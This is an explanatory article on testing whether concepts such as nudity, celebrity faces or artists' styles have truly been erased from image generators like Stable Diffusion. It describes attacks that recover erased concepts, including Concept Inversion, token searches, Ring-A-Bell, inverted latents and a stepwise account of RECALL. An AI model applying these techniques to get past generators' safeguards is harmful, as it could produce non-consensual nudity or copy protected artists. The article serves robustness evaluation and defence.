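# How to test claims that a concept has been erased from an image generator

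## Concept erasure and what it means to attack it

Concept erasure means changing a trained image generator, or the way it runs, so that it stops producing one chosen thing. Researchers call that thing the concept and the treated generator the erased model. The concept may be nudity, a celebrity's face or a living painter's style, though in laboratory tests it is often something harmless, such as a church or a parachute. Most of the early methods date from 2022 and 2023, after the open release of Stable Diffusion let anyone with a good graphics card run a capable text-to-image model.

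The older remedies had weaknesses. Stable Diffusion came with a filter that withholds suspect images, but a user who has the code can switch it off. Its developers also trained version 2.0 on data with explicit pictures removed. That took 150,000 GPU-hours, and a nudity detector still flagged 417 of the new model's images on a standard list of 4,703 prompts, against 796 for version 1.4. *Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues, 2023), which reports these counts, proposes editing the concept out of the finished model instead. It claims that this method "cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". That claim covers every input a user could supply, of which any list of test prompts is only a sample.

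### From prompt to image

Stable Diffusion is a latent diffusion model, a design that Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, introduced to save computation. An encoder network compresses each training image into a much smaller grid of numbers, the latent, and a decoder turns a latent back into pixels. Everything in between happens on the small grid. During training, the developers add a known amount of random noise to a latent and adjust a second network until it predicts that noise from the noisy latent and the caption. The quantity they minimise is

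$$\mathbb{E}\,\big\|\epsilon-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)\big\|^2$$

where $\epsilon$ is the noise they added, $z_t$ the latent at noise level $t$, $c$ the caption in numerical form and $\theta$ the network's weights.

Generation runs the process backwards:

1. The text encoder, usually that of CLIP (a model trained to match pictures with captions), splits the prompt into tokens and turns them into vectors. These vectors are the text embedding, $c$.
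2. The program draws a latent of pure random noise, the starting noise. A number called the seed determines the draw, so that a user can repeat it.
3. The denoising network, a U-Net, predicts the noise in the current latent, with the embedding as a second input.
4. The sampler removes part of the predicted noise and goes back to step 3, commonly a few dozen times.
5. The decoder turns the last latent into an image.

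The embedding enters step 3 through the network's cross-attention layers. Each location in the half-finished picture supplies a query vector $q$. Each layer has its own pair of matrices, $W_k$ and $W_v$, which turn each token's vector $c$ into a key, $k=W_kc$, and a value, $v=W_vc$. The layer compares queries with keys to determine how much each location draws on each token, then adds the values to the picture in those proportions. Anything the word "church" contributes to an image therefore passes through these matrices. The remaining layers hold visual knowledge too. Gandikota and colleagues compared two similar pictures of cars, only one of which came from a prompt containing the word "car". The cross-attention contribution depended on the word, but the self-attention layers built car-like features in both cases.

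One more device shapes the result. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, trained a single network both with and without the condition (here, the caption) and combined its two predictions at every step:

$$\tilde\epsilon=\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)+\alpha\,\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,t)\big]$$

The first term is the prediction for an empty prompt. The bracketed term is the change the prompt makes to that prediction, and the guidance scale $\alpha$, often set to 7.5, amplifies it. A larger $\alpha$ gives images that match the prompt better but vary less. A minus sign in front of the bracket would steer the image away from what the prompt describes, and two of the three families of erasure methods rely on this.

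### Three families of erasure

*A Comprehensive Survey on Concept Erasure in Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Kim and Qi, 2025) sorts erasure methods into those that fine-tune the weights, those that compute new weights in one step, and those that leave the weights alone and intervene during generation.

The standard example of fine-tuning is Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), the method of Gandikota and colleagues. It needs the concept's name and no pictures. The aim is to make an image less probable the more strongly the original model associates it with the concept:

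$$P_\theta(x)\propto \frac{P_{\theta^*}(x)}{P_{\theta^*}(c\,|\,x)^{\eta}}$$

Here $\theta^*$ stands for the original weights, $\theta$ for the new ones, and $\eta$ for the strength of the erasure. Bayes' rule, together with the link between probabilities and noise predictions in diffusion models, turns this into a training target:

$$\epsilon_\theta(x_t,c,t)\;\leftarrow\;\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)-\eta\,\big[\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,c,t)-\epsilon_{\theta^*}(x_t,t)\big]$$

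Given the prompt "church", the new model should predict what the original would have predicted for an empty prompt, minus the shift that "church" used to cause. This is the guidance formula with the sign reversed. At each training step, the program uses the new model to generate a partly denoised image for "church". It then gets a frozen copy of the original to make predictions for that image with and without the prompt, combines them as above, and adjusts the new model's weights to bring its prediction closer to the result. A thousand steps are enough. If the prediction for the empty prompt stays the same, a fully trained model with $\eta=1$ pushes the image away from churches exactly as hard as the original pulled it towards them, because substituting the target into the guidance formula changes the sign of the bracket.

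Increasing the erasure strength $\eta$ removes more of the concept but also does more damage to unrelated images. With nudity as the concept, $\eta=1$ removed 83% of cases and reduced accuracy on images of ordinary objects by 7%, while $\eta=10$ removed 92% and reduced accuracy by 34%. ESD also has variants that retrain different layers. ESD-x retrains only the cross-attention layers and suits a named style. ESD-u retrains the other layers of the U-Net and suits concepts that should not appear even when the prompt does not name them. "ESD" in a results table can therefore refer to rather different models. *Continual Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models by Suppressing Cross-Edit Interference* (2026) still compares against ESD, but uses ESD-x with 200 iterations per erasure step and ten times the original learning rate.

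Unified Concept Editing (UCE) does without iterative training. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023), in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*, change only $W_k$ and $W_v$. They choose a harmless destination for each unwanted concept, for instance "art" for the name of the painter Kelly McKernan, and look for the matrix $W$ that minimises

$$\sum_{c_i\in E}\|Wc_i-v_i^*\|^2+\sum_{c_j\in P}\|Wc_j-W^{\text{old}}c_j\|^2,\qquad v_i^*=W^{\text{old}}c_*$$

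$E$ is the list of concepts to erase, $P$ the list to preserve and $c_*$ the destination. The first sum sends the painter's name to where "art" used to go. The second keeps everything on the preserve list in place. This is a least-squares problem, and it has an exact solution:

$$W=\Big(\sum_{E}v_i^*c_i^{T}+\sum_{P}W^{\text{old}}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)\Big(\sum_{E}c_ic_i^{T}+\sum_{P}c_jc_j^{T}\Big)^{-1}$$

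A UCE edit takes less than a minute. It worked for erasing about a hundred artists at once, but general image quality collapsed at five hundred. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) keeps UCE as a baseline, partly because it works on any architecture with linear cross-attention projections.

The third family steers the sampler. Its simplest member, the negative prompt, came from the Stable Diffusion user community: in the guidance formula, the prediction for the unwanted concept takes the place of the prediction for the empty prompt, so that every step moves away from the concept. Safe Latent Diffusion, by Schramowski, Brack and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Latent Diffusion*, is more selective. It keeps the empty prompt and subtracts a safety term $\gamma$ inside the bracket:

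$$\epsilon_\theta(z_t)+s_g\big[\epsilon_\theta(z_t,c_p)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t)-\gamma\big]$$

Here $c_p$ is the user's prompt and $s_g$ is the guidance scale. The term $\gamma$ points towards a written description of the unwanted content, and the method computes its size separately for each number in the latent. The size is zero where the prompt is not leading towards that content and larger where it is. The method does not apply the term during the first steps, called the warm-up period, which preserves the image's overall composition. The weights do not change, so a user who runs the model on their own computer can delete the term. This is less of a problem on a hosted service, where users can't access the code.

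All three examples identify the concept by text. ESD trains on the embedding of "church", UCE moves the embedding of a name, and the steering methods work from a written description. None of these equations constrains what the model does with a vector that no ordinary word produces. The effect may well spread from the name to nearby vectors, but experiments are needed to show whether it does and how far.

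### What the papers offer as evidence

The usual experiment has three parts: a fixed prompt set, a detector and a measure of what else the erasure changed. The experimenter chooses the test prompts in a fixed prompt set in advance, without regard to the erased model being tested. The detector is whatever decides whether an image shows the concept.

To test the erasure of objects, Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with one of ten easily recognised classes from the Imagenette data set erased. They generated 500 images per class with the prompt "an image of a [class name]" and counted how often a standard image classifier, ResNet-50, ranked the class first. The UCE paper repeated this test.

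| Images the classifier assigns to the class (%) | Original model | ESD-u | UCE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Church, after erasing church | 73.8 | 54.2 | 8.4 |
| Parachute, after erasing parachute | 98.0 | 23.8 | 1.4 |
| French horn, after erasing French horn | 99.6 | 0.4 | 0.0 |
| Erased class, average of ten models | 78.2 | 12.6 | 2.6 |
| The nine other classes, average | 78.2 | 63.2 | 79.8 |

The last row shows retention, which is how well the erased model still produces everything else. Erasing the French horn with ESD-u gave a near-perfect figure for the horn but lowered accuracy on the other nine classes from 75.8% to 49.4%.

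The usual prompt list for nudity is I2P, which contains 4,703 prompts that Schramowski and colleagues collected from real users. Many of the prompts do not mention nudity, so a search for forbidden words would miss them. ESD-u cut the number of flagged images from 796 to 134. To check general quality, papers commonly generate images for 30,000 captions from the COCO photograph collection and report two scores: the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares the statistics of generated and real images, and the CLIP score, which rates how well each image matches its caption. The name of Kim and Qi's "erasure success rate" can mislead readers who compare papers, because it measures the share of images in which the classifier still finds the concept, so lower is better.

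The ESD paper also tested whether erasing one phrase for a concept affects other phrases for it. It erased five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Famous Tower in Paris", each in a separate model, and then prompted each model with the tower's name. The original model drew the tower in 79 of 100 images, and the erased models drew it in 38 on average. The paper reports similar results when the name was erased and the paraphrases were used as prompts. The effect therefore spreads to related wording, but incompletely. However, people wrote all of these prompts without looking for weaknesses in a particular erased model, and the figures are averages over such prompts.

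### Adaptive and replayed attacks

An attacker deliberately looks for weaknesses. What the attacker can access matters a great deal. A white-box attacker has the model's weights and can compute gradients, which show how a small change in the input would alter the output. A black-box attacker has neither and can only send inputs and look at images. Kim and Qi, who make a similar distinction, call access to the diffusion model rare in real-world scenarios. That is fair for a commercial service but not for a model that anyone can download, and making weights safe to distribute was one of the stated purposes of ESD.

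An adaptive attack is designed for a particular defence by someone who knows how that defence works. A replayed attack takes adversarial prompts found on one model and reuses them unchanged on another. Ready-made collections of such prompts, including the Ring-A-Bell data set and the MMA-Diffusion benchmark, take little compute to run. But when a tester replays one of these collections against a new erased model, it is like any other fixed prompt set, except that the prompts are more strangely worded.

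Suppose ESD has removed "church" from a copy of Stable Diffusion. A tester asks for "a photo of a church" 500 times, and the classifier finds a church in 0.8% of the images, compared with 79.6% before erasure. Suppose also that "chapel", "cathedral" and "house of worship" produce churches no more often, and that a list of adversarial prompts from another model fails too. The erasure has then passed every fixed test. The tester now collects a few photographs of churches and adds an invented word to the vocabulary, leaving the model's weights unchanged. Starting from an arbitrary vector for that word, the tester adjusts the vector by gradient descent to minimise the ordinary training loss from above, until the erased model predicts the noise in the church photographs well. When the invented word replaces "church" in the prompt, 87.4% of the images show a church.

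The near-synonyms and the replayed list are invented for illustration. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023) measured the three percentages in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*. Their 0.8% is far below the 54.2% for church in the ESD paper's own table, so two runs of one method can differ widely even on plain prompts. Pham and colleagues also tested whether the search might have taught the model about churches from scratch. They found that the technique works much worse for things poorly represented in the model's training data, which is evidence against that possibility.

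Running a search on the right model does not always make an attack adaptive. The standard search worked against ESD but failed against the negative prompt, because it did not account for the altered guidance formula. When Pham and colleagues added that formula to the quantity they were minimising, they recovered the concept. If they had stopped after the first attempt, they would have reported the negative prompt as robust.

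How much this matters depends on what the claim is for. A company that wants to spare ordinary users an unexpected nude can learn a good deal from a fixed prompt set, because its users type ordinary prompts. An artist who has been told that a style is gone from a downloadable model needs to know whether someone who tries can get it back. One success is enough to undermine that claim, and whoever finds a working vector can share it with people who couldn't have run the search themselves.

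## How the first erasure methods were tested and then broken

On the ESD project page, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that the advantage of their method over earlier safeguards is that "it is not easy to circumvent because it modifies weights". Their ICCV 2023 abstract kept the stronger claim that it "cannot be circumvented". Both statements contrast ESD with filters and steering code, which a user can delete. The contrast is real, but it only addresses attackers who try to remove the safeguard.

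The evidence for ESD also included a study of artists' styles. Thirteen people looked at five real works by an artist and rated from 1 to 5 how confident they were that a sixth image was by the same artist. The generated images came from prompts such as "Art by [artist]". Real works averaged 3.85, and imitations by the original Stable Diffusion averaged 3.21. After erasure with ESD-x, the average was 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for the negative prompt. Gandikota and colleagues disclosed that some erasures of objects were shallow. The edited model sometimes left out the crosses on churches or the ribs of parachutes and drew the rest.

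Gandikota and colleagues then used the same kind of tests to compare UCE with ESD and other fine-tuning methods. A new method could therefore count as progress if it scored lower than ESD on prompts that name the concept, even if no one had tried to break either method.

The attacks came within months, most of them on Stable Diffusion 1.4. Their success rates apply to the erasure methods of 2023. Developers have since built methods specifically to withstand such attacks, so these figures don't represent the current state of concept erasure.

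### One search against seven methods

Pham and colleagues collected every erasure method for Stable Diffusion that they could find up to 19 September 2023. These were ESD, UCE, the negative prompt, Safe Latent Diffusion and three more methods based on fine-tuning. Selective Amnesia trains the model to produce substitute images, such as clowns, when it receives the unwanted name. Ablating Concepts overwrites the concept with a broader or similar one. Forget-Me-Not weakens the attention from image locations to the concept's word. Pham and colleagues used the developers' erased models where available and otherwise trained their own with the published code.

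Their attacker has the erased model's weights, knows which method produced it, can find example pictures on the web and has a fair amount of computing power. They don't let the attacker change the weights, because anyone could restore a concept by fine-tuning the model on enough pictures of it. Instead, the attacker searches for a word vector, as in the church example above. They call this search Concept Inversion. It adapts Textual Inversion, a technique for giving a user's own object or style a new word in the model's vocabulary. The search usually took 1,000 steps on a single A100 graphics processor, and 5,000 for faces. It needed a modified objective for Safe Latent Diffusion and for the negative prompt.

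Pham and colleagues ran the experiment on four kinds of concept. The last two rows give averages over all seven methods.

| | Styles | Objects | Identities | Nudity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Erased concepts | Six artistic styles | Ten Imagenette classes | Brad Pitt, Angelina Jolie | Nudity |
| Pictures for the search | 6 per style | 30 per class | 25 per person | 382 |
| Test images per model | 10 | 500 | 500 | 4,703 (I2P prompts) |
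| Detector | 50 people, rating from 1 to 5 | ResNet-50 classifier | GIPHY celebrity detector | NudeNet, average count of exposed body parts |
| Original model | Below 3.7 | 77.9% | 90.9% | 99.75 |
| Erased models | 1.31 | 9.89% | 8.15% | 26.21 |
| Erased models under attack | 3.7 | 57.94% | 67.13% | 170.93 |

The figure of 67.13% comes from the text of the paper. The per-method averages in its table give 65.6%, which changes nothing of substance.

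For styles and nudity, the attacked models scored higher than the original model had before erasure. This doesn't mean that erasure strengthened the concept. In the nudity test, the original model received the I2P prompts unchanged, many of which never ask for nudity, while the attacked models received the same prompts with the learned word in front. A fairer comparison would have put an explicit word in front of the original model's prompts too. For styles, the search fits the vector to real works by the artist, which may well produce a closer imitation than the artist's name does. The results for objects and identities are easier to interpret because the learned word replaces the name in an otherwise identical prompt.

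### Where the attack failed

Pham and colleagues conclude that all seven methods "can be fully circumvented". Their results for objects are less uniform. Each cell below gives the percentage of images that the classifier assigned to the erased class, first when the prompt used the class name and then when it used the learned word.

| | Ten-class average | Church | French horn | Parachute | English springer |
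|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 77.9 | 79.6 | 99.3 | 96.2 | 93.6 |
| ESD | 0.2 → 60.1 | 0.8 → 87.4 | 0.0 → 81.6 | 0.0 → 94.2 | 0.2 → 48.2 |
| UCE | 2.9 → 59.4 | 10.0 → 82.2 | 0.4 → 99.4 | 1.6 → 94.2 | 0.0 → 69.6 |
| Forget-Me-Not | 3.9 → 44.6 | 0.0 → 0.0 | 0.0 → 59.0 | 2.0 → 93.4 | 0.0 → 0.0 |
| Ablating Concepts | 0.04 → 45.5 | 0.4 → 72.6 | 0.0 → 66.6 | 0.0 → 92.4 | 0.0 → 32.6 |
| Selective Amnesia | 10.6 → 40.3 | 56.2 → 65.6 | 0.2 → 87.0 | 22.6 → 78.6 | 0.0 → 8.2 |
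| Negative prompt | 28.6 → 76.2 | 25.4 → 78.4 | 62.4 → 99.0 | 32.8 → 77.2 | 27.0 → 90.4 |
| Safe Latent Diffusion (medium) | 23.0 → 79.5 | 20.6 → 72.0 | 17.0 → 97.6 | 52.8 → 95.8 | 24.6 → 96.4 |

Some of these models often produced the erased concept without any attack. With the negative prompt in place, 62.4% of the images for "French horn" still showed one, and Selective Amnesia left churches in 56.2% of images. These results are hard to reconcile with the paper's remark that all seven methods are effective whenever the prompt names the concept.

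The full results cover ten classes and seven methods. Leaving out the cassette player, which the original model gets right only 6.4% of the time, there are 63 combinations. Accuracy after the attack stayed below 10% in five of them: Forget-Me-Not on the church (0%), English springer (0%) and chain saw (0.2%), and Selective Amnesia on the chain saw (2.0%) and English springer (8.2%). On average, the attack brought accuracy back to about three-quarters of the original level.

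In an appendix, Pham and colleagues acknowledge "a small handful of cases" in which the attack failed. They say the models in these cases can draw badly even when the prompt has nothing to do with the erased concept, so they are of little practical use. This is plausible, since a model that has lost the ability to draw buildings won't draw churches either. But the appendix supports it only with sample pictures, made with a prompt for Van Gogh's style, and gives no retention scores for the church or springer models. The published numbers don't show whether the concept is gone, the model is damaged, or the search got stuck.

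The zeros also may not reflect Forget-Me-Not itself. Its developers had released training scripts only for identities and no training details, so Pham and colleagues adjusted the settings themselves until the erasure looked effective. For objects, they retrained the layers outside cross-attention, although they describe the method as retraining the cross-attention layers. Zhang, Jia and colleagues (2023), in *To Generate or Not?*, tested another Forget-Me-Not model with "church" erased. It still drew churches for 52% of unaltered prompts, and for 96% when they attacked it.

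Later work gives another reason not to treat a failed search as proof of removal. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (2025) reports that a probe which injects extra noise during sampling can bring back "church" in models treated with UCE and both variants of ESD, even where Textual Inversion fails.

"Fully" is therefore too strong, but the results show that one kind of search, with small adjustments, recovered most of the tested object classes from each of the seven methods. That is enough to refute the claim made for ESD.

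### The input-filtering hypothesis

The same search defeated all seven methods, which is surprising because they work in quite different ways. Pham and colleagues suggest that each method acts, in effect, as a filter on the input. The model stops responding to the concept's name and similar wording, but it can still draw the concept when given other input vectors. If they are right, the methods passed the earlier tests because the test prompts lay in the same small region of inputs that the erasure had changed.

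The most interesting evidence from Pham and colleagues is a transfer test. They took a vector learned on a model with Van Gogh's style erased, gave it to the original Stable Diffusion 1.4, and again got pictures in Van Gogh's style. This suggests that the vector is a second name for the style, which worked all along and which the edit never touched. If the vector instead exploited a peculiarity of the erased model, for example by cancelling out the edit, there would be little reason to expect it to produce the style in the original. They also used CLIP to score how well the learned vectors reproduce a concept and how well they combine with prompts for new scenes, and the erased models did about as well as the original on both.

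I would put limited weight on the transfer test, because it consists of sample pictures for a single style, without a success rate.

The hypothesis that the knowledge survives is true by construction for the negative prompt and Safe Latent Diffusion, since neither method changes the weights. For ESD, "filter" can only describe the behaviour. The ESD models for objects had new weights in the layers that do not read the prompt, so nothing in them literally screens the input, yet the attack raised their average from 0.2% to 60.1%. Pham and colleagues leave the reason to future work. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* later distinguished two mechanisms. An erasure may interfere with the way the prompt guides generation, which roughly matches input filtering, or it may make the concept less likely under any prompt or none, which is the only one of the two that could amount to removal.

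### Attacks that end in ordinary text

Concept Inversion produces a vector that the attacker has to load into the model's vocabulary, which is why Kim and Qi place it among the attacks that need access to the diffusion model. A website that offers only a text box gives no such access, so a defender could still have hoped that text alone would not bring the concept back. Three other groups tested this in September and October 2023 with attacks that produce real tokens, which anyone can copy and paste.

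Prompting4Debugging, or P4D, by Chin, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Prompting4Debugging*, uses the original model as a guide. It looks for a token sequence $p$ that makes the erased model (weights $\theta$) predict the same noise as the original model (weights $\theta^*$) predicts for the plain request $c$:

$$\min_p\;\big\|\epsilon_{\theta^*}(z_t,c,t)-\epsilon_\theta(z_t,p,t)\big\|^2$$

The search adjusts continuous vectors but replaces each with the nearest vocabulary entry before computing the loss, so the result is always text. Chin and colleagues started from "safe" prompts, which produced the concept in the original model but not in the protected one. They could turn about half of these into prompts that produced the concept in the protected model. For an ESD model with the French horn erased, two versions of the attack together succeeded in 72.74% of cases.

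For that figure, a case counted as a success if any of three images showed a horn, and inserting random tokens into the prompt succeeded in 18.85% of cases. The French horn prompts were also a single sentence repeated with different seeds. Still, optimised tokens succeeded far more often than random ones. Chin and colleagues concluded that evaluations on limited sets of safe prompts "can lead to a false sense of safety". They added that some defences interfere with the search itself. They found more working prompts when they switched off the guidance in Safe Latent Diffusion during the search and restored it for the test.

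UnlearnDiffAtk, an attack by Zhang and colleagues, does not need the original model. Given one picture of the concept, it searches for three to five tokens that, when put in front of the prompt, make the erased model predict the noise in that picture well. It uses the same loss as Concept Inversion but searches only real tokens. With 50 prompts per class, the attack raised the success rate against ESD from 14% to 60% for church and from 4% to 54% for parachute. Pham and colleagues had reached 87.4% and 94.2% with free vectors. Restricting the search to real tokens probably lowers the success rate, but the two sets of figures are not strictly comparable, because Zhang's group counted prompts, Pham's group counted images, and they tested different copies of ESD.

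Zhang and colleagues complained that the field had no "systematic and reliable benchmark" for robustness. They could not reproduce UCE's erasure of nudity, so they tested UCE only on Van Gogh's style. The erased model produced that style for 62% of prompts before any attack and for 94% after it.

Ring-A-Bell needs the least access. Hsu, Tsai and colleagues (2023), in *Ring-A-Bell! How Reliable are Concept Removal Methods for Diffusion Models?*, construct the attack using only a text encoder such as CLIP's, without access to the model under attack. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, subtract one embedding from the other, and average the differences to get a direction for the concept. They add this direction to the embedding of a harmless prompt, then use a genetic algorithm to search for real tokens whose embedding is close to the sum.

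Hsu and colleagues report that their prompts raised the success rate by more than 30% for most removal methods. In their nudity test, six of the seven protected configurations gained over 30 percentage points, while ESD rose from 12.63% to 35.79%. They acknowledge that the safety mechanisms had done well in their developers' own evaluations, but describe their effectiveness against a wide range of prompts as "largely unexplored". Part of the gain arose because the new prompts elicit the concept more strongly, since the rate also rose on the unprotected Stable Diffusion, from 52.63% to 93.68%. Ring-A-Bell searches for prompts without using the protected model, so a low score is weak evidence that an erasure is robust, though a high score still counts fully against it.

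## Methods hardened against prompt attacks, and the attacks that came next

The attacks of 2023 also helped defenders, because each automatically finds inputs that an erasure has missed. In 2024, developers began running such searches during training and erasing whatever they found. RACE, RECE, Receler and AdvUnlearn, all released in 2024, take this approach, as does STEREO, released in 2025. Other groups then tested four of these five methods with new attacks, some of which use no text.

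### An attack inside the training loop

Yin, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Robust Adversarial Concept Erasure in Diffusion Models*, describe the common scheme as two optimisation problems that a program solves in turn:

$$c_{\text{adv}}\leftarrow\arg\min_{c}\,\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}(c;\theta),\qquad \theta\leftarrow\arg\min_{\theta}\,\mathcal L_{\text{era}}(\theta;c_{\text{adv}})$$

To solve the first problem, the program keeps the weights $\theta$ fixed and searches for an input $c_{\text{adv}}$ that makes the current model draw the concept. To solve the second, it changes the weights until that input no longer produces the concept. It then returns to the first problem, because another input may still produce the concept with the new weights. To erase "church", for example, it might remove the response to the word, find a vector that still produces churches, remove the response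 to that vector, and continue for a set number of rounds.

The usual search loss $\mathcal L_{\text{adv}}$ is the error in predicting the noise in a picture of the concept, which Concept Inversion and UnlearnDiffAtk also minimise. It works as a search target because a diffusion model can act as a classifier. The better the model predicts the noise in a picture when given a caption, the more likely that caption is to describe the picture. The erasure loss $\mathcal L_{\text{era}}$ can be an ordinary one, such as ESD's, with $c_{\text{adv}}$ in place of the concept's name.

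The five methods implement this scheme differently. RACE and AdvUnlearn search over continuous vectors. RACE then retrains the denoising network, while AdvUnlearn can retrain either that network or the text encoder. RECE computes its new weights exactly, as UCE does. *REFORGE* (Zou, Li and colleagues, 2026) summarises RECE as a loop that eliminates derived embeddings, with an extra term to preserve image quality. *M-ErasureBench* (Weng, Liao and colleagues, 2025) describes Receler as optimising adversarial prompts during training, fine-tuning only a small number of parameters and letting the developer set the strength of the erasure. STEREO's developers describe it as a two-stage framework with the same purpose.

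Running an attack in every training round takes a lot of computation, so developers simplify it. The search loss is an average over noise levels and noise draws, and estimating it accurately takes several samples at every search step. AdvUnlearn draws one new sample per step, while RACE reuses one sample for the whole search.

Yin and colleagues measured how much these shortcuts weaken the search. They took ESD models that were only partly trained to forget Van Gogh's style, nudity or churches, and ran ten search steps on each in three ways: with ten samples per step, with one new sample per step, and with a single sample throughout. They then made 100 images from the resulting vectors and used CLIP to score how well the images matched the concept. The scores for church were 25.23, 24.32 and 23.95, and the averages over the three concepts were 26.22, 24.97 and 23.79. For Van Gogh, one new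 sample per step did almost as well as ten (27.24 against 27.27). These differences are fairly small, and CLIP scores don't measure how often an attack succeeds. Developers still have a sound reason to shorten the search, because they have to repeat it in every round of training, while someone who attacks a finished model runs it once and can use the 1,000 steps of Concept Inversion.

### Gains against text, and where they stop

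In *TINA*, Xiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) retested three of the hardened methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4 with attacks from 2023. They reused 95 published prompts for Ring-A-Bell, but ran UnlearnDiffAtk's token search and Concept Inversion anew on each erased model, with 142 prompts for nudity and 50 test images for Van Gogh's style. The table gives the attacks' success rates in per cent, with ESD and UCE for comparison.

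| | Nudity: Ring-A-Bell | Nudity: UnlearnDiffAtk | Nudity: Concept Inversion | Van Gogh: UnlearnDiffAtk | Van Gogh: Concept Inversion |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD | 50.53 | 76.05 | 74.65 | 32 | 8 |
| UCE | 29.47 | 78.87 | 49.30 | – | – |
| RECE | 10.53 | 63.38 | 66.90 | 64 | 40 |
| AdvUnlearn | 2.11 | 23.24 | 76.76 | 2 | 44 |
| STEREO | 8.42 | 25.35 | 16.90 | 0 | 4 |

The token search succeeded much less often against AdvUnlearn and STEREO. For nudity, it worked in about a quarter of cases, compared with three-quarters for ESD, and for Van Gogh it almost never worked. STEREO also resisted Concept Inversion on both concepts. On the tench (a fish from the Imagenette classes), two token searches and Concept Inversion each succeeded against STEREO in at most 2% of cases.

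AdvUnlearn did not resist Concept Inversion. The attack worked as well on AdvUnlearn as on ESD for nudity, and much better on AdvUnlearn for Van Gogh's style. This is surprising because AdvUnlearn also trains against vectors. One possible reason is that its training search starts close to the concept's name, with a small random change, and may never reach the more distant vectors that a long search can find.

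RECE's gains were modest. Compared with UCE, it lowered the token search's success rate for nudity by about 15 points but raised Concept Inversion's by almost 18. On Van Gogh's style, both attacks succeeded more often against RECE than against plain ESD.

Low rates in such a table don't prove that adversarial training caused them. SalUn, a general method for making models forget, doesn't train against attacks, as far as Xiang and colleagues describe it. Yet UnlearnDiffAtk succeeded against it in only 13.38% of nudity cases and Concept Inversion in 2.82%, both lower than the figures for STEREO. Against Scissorhands, a similar method, each of the three text-side attacks succeeded in 6% or less of tench cases. The comparison includes no retention scores, so a low rate could also mean that a method did more damage to the model.

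Weng and colleagues tested Receler alongside ESD and UCE, using each method to erase each of the ten classes of the CIFAR-10 image collection (airplane, cat, ship and so on) from Stable Diffusion 1.4. Five prompt templates and 30 seeds gave 150 prompts per class, and they used the object detector GroundingDINO to check whether the class appeared. Plain prompts produced the erased class in 26.5% of images with ESD, 18.5% with UCE and 15.0% with Receler. When Ring-A-Bell was used to alter the prompts, the rate rose to 66.7% for ESD and 36.9% for UCE but barely changed for Receler, at 14.8%.

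Weng and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "effectively mitigates such attacks". This holds for Ring-A-Bell's prompts, but the result doesn't show how well Receler would resist a token search aimed at Receler itself.

### Learned embeddings and inverted latents

M-ErasureBench's main contribution is to vary how the concept enters the model. Many users of image generators supply more than text, such as a word vector learned from photographs or an existing picture that they want to edit. Weng and colleagues test whether erasure holds for both kinds of input.

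For the first, they used Textual Inversion to learn a vector for a new word from each reference image, with 1,500 optimisation steps, and put the word into the prompt templates. For the second, they used DDIM (Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models), a deterministic sampler that always produces the same picture from the same starting noise and prompt. This makes it possible to run the process approximately backwards and recover starting noise that leads to a given picture, called an inverted latent.

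Each test has two versions. In the white-box version, the tester does the learning or inversion on the erased model. In the black-box version, the tester does it on the original Stable Diffusion and transfers the result to the erased model. The table gives the percentage of images in which the detector found the erased class.

| | ESD | UCE | Receler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompts | 26.5 | 18.5 | 15.0 |
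| Ring-A-Bell prompts | 66.7 | 36.9 | 14.8 |
| Vector learned on the original model | 41.2 | 35.7 | 12.4 |
| Vector learned on the erased model | 91.1 | 90.4 | 56.0 |
| Latent from the original model, empty prompt | 57.3 | 95.2 | 79.0 |
| Latent from the erased model, empty prompt | 92.9 | 94.9 | 94.4 |

Receler's advantage is large for text and for transferred vectors. It shrinks when the tester learns the vector on the erased model and disappears when generation starts from a latent inverted on that model. Weng and colleagues also added slight random noise to the reference images before learning the transferred vectors. This raised the rate to 74.0% for ESD and 54.2% for UCE, but raised Receler's only marginally.

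In the white-box test, the erased class was less likely to appear when the prompt accompanying the latent named it. For all three methods, the class came back in over 92% of images with an empty prompt, over 70% with the prompt "image", and over 50% with the class name. This pattern fits the input-filtering hypothesis of Pham and colleagues.

UCE's results also support this. UCE edits only the matrices that process the prompt, so with an empty prompt its network should behave almost like the original. A latent from the original model worked just as well on it as one from the erased model (95.2% against 94.9%). The transferred latent did much worse on ESD, at 57.3%, probably because ESD had changed how the network denoises in general, so the original model's starting noise no longer led to the same picture.

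### Attacks that add a picture to the prompt

Stable Diffusion can redraw a picture supplied with the prompt. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Image Can Bring Your Memory Back*, used this function in an attack called RECALL. RECALL requires the erased model's weights and one reference picture of the concept, and it leaves the text prompt unchanged.

1. The attacker blends the reference picture with random noise, one part picture to three parts noise, and encodes the result as a latent.
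2. At each of up to 50 noise levels, the attacker adds the same noise to this latent and to the latent of the reference picture, and asks the erased model to predict the noise in both.
3. Up to 20 gradient updates per level adjust the blended latent to bring the two predictions closer together. At intervals, the attacker also mixes in a little of the reference latent.
4. The attacker decodes the adjusted latent into a picture and gives it to the erased model with the original prompt.

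The paper's general formula subtracts the gradient in step 3, but its detailed algorithm adds it, so anyone reimplementing the attack should check the released code.

Liu and colleagues tested ten erasure methods, including AdvUnlearn, RECE and Receler, on four tasks, which gave forty erased models based on Stable Diffusion 1.4. The table gives average success rates across the ten methods, in per cent.

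| | Prompt alone | Prompt and unmodified reference picture | UnlearnDiffAtk | RECALL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nudity (I2P prompts) | 24.30 | 27.74 | 63.87 | 80.77 |
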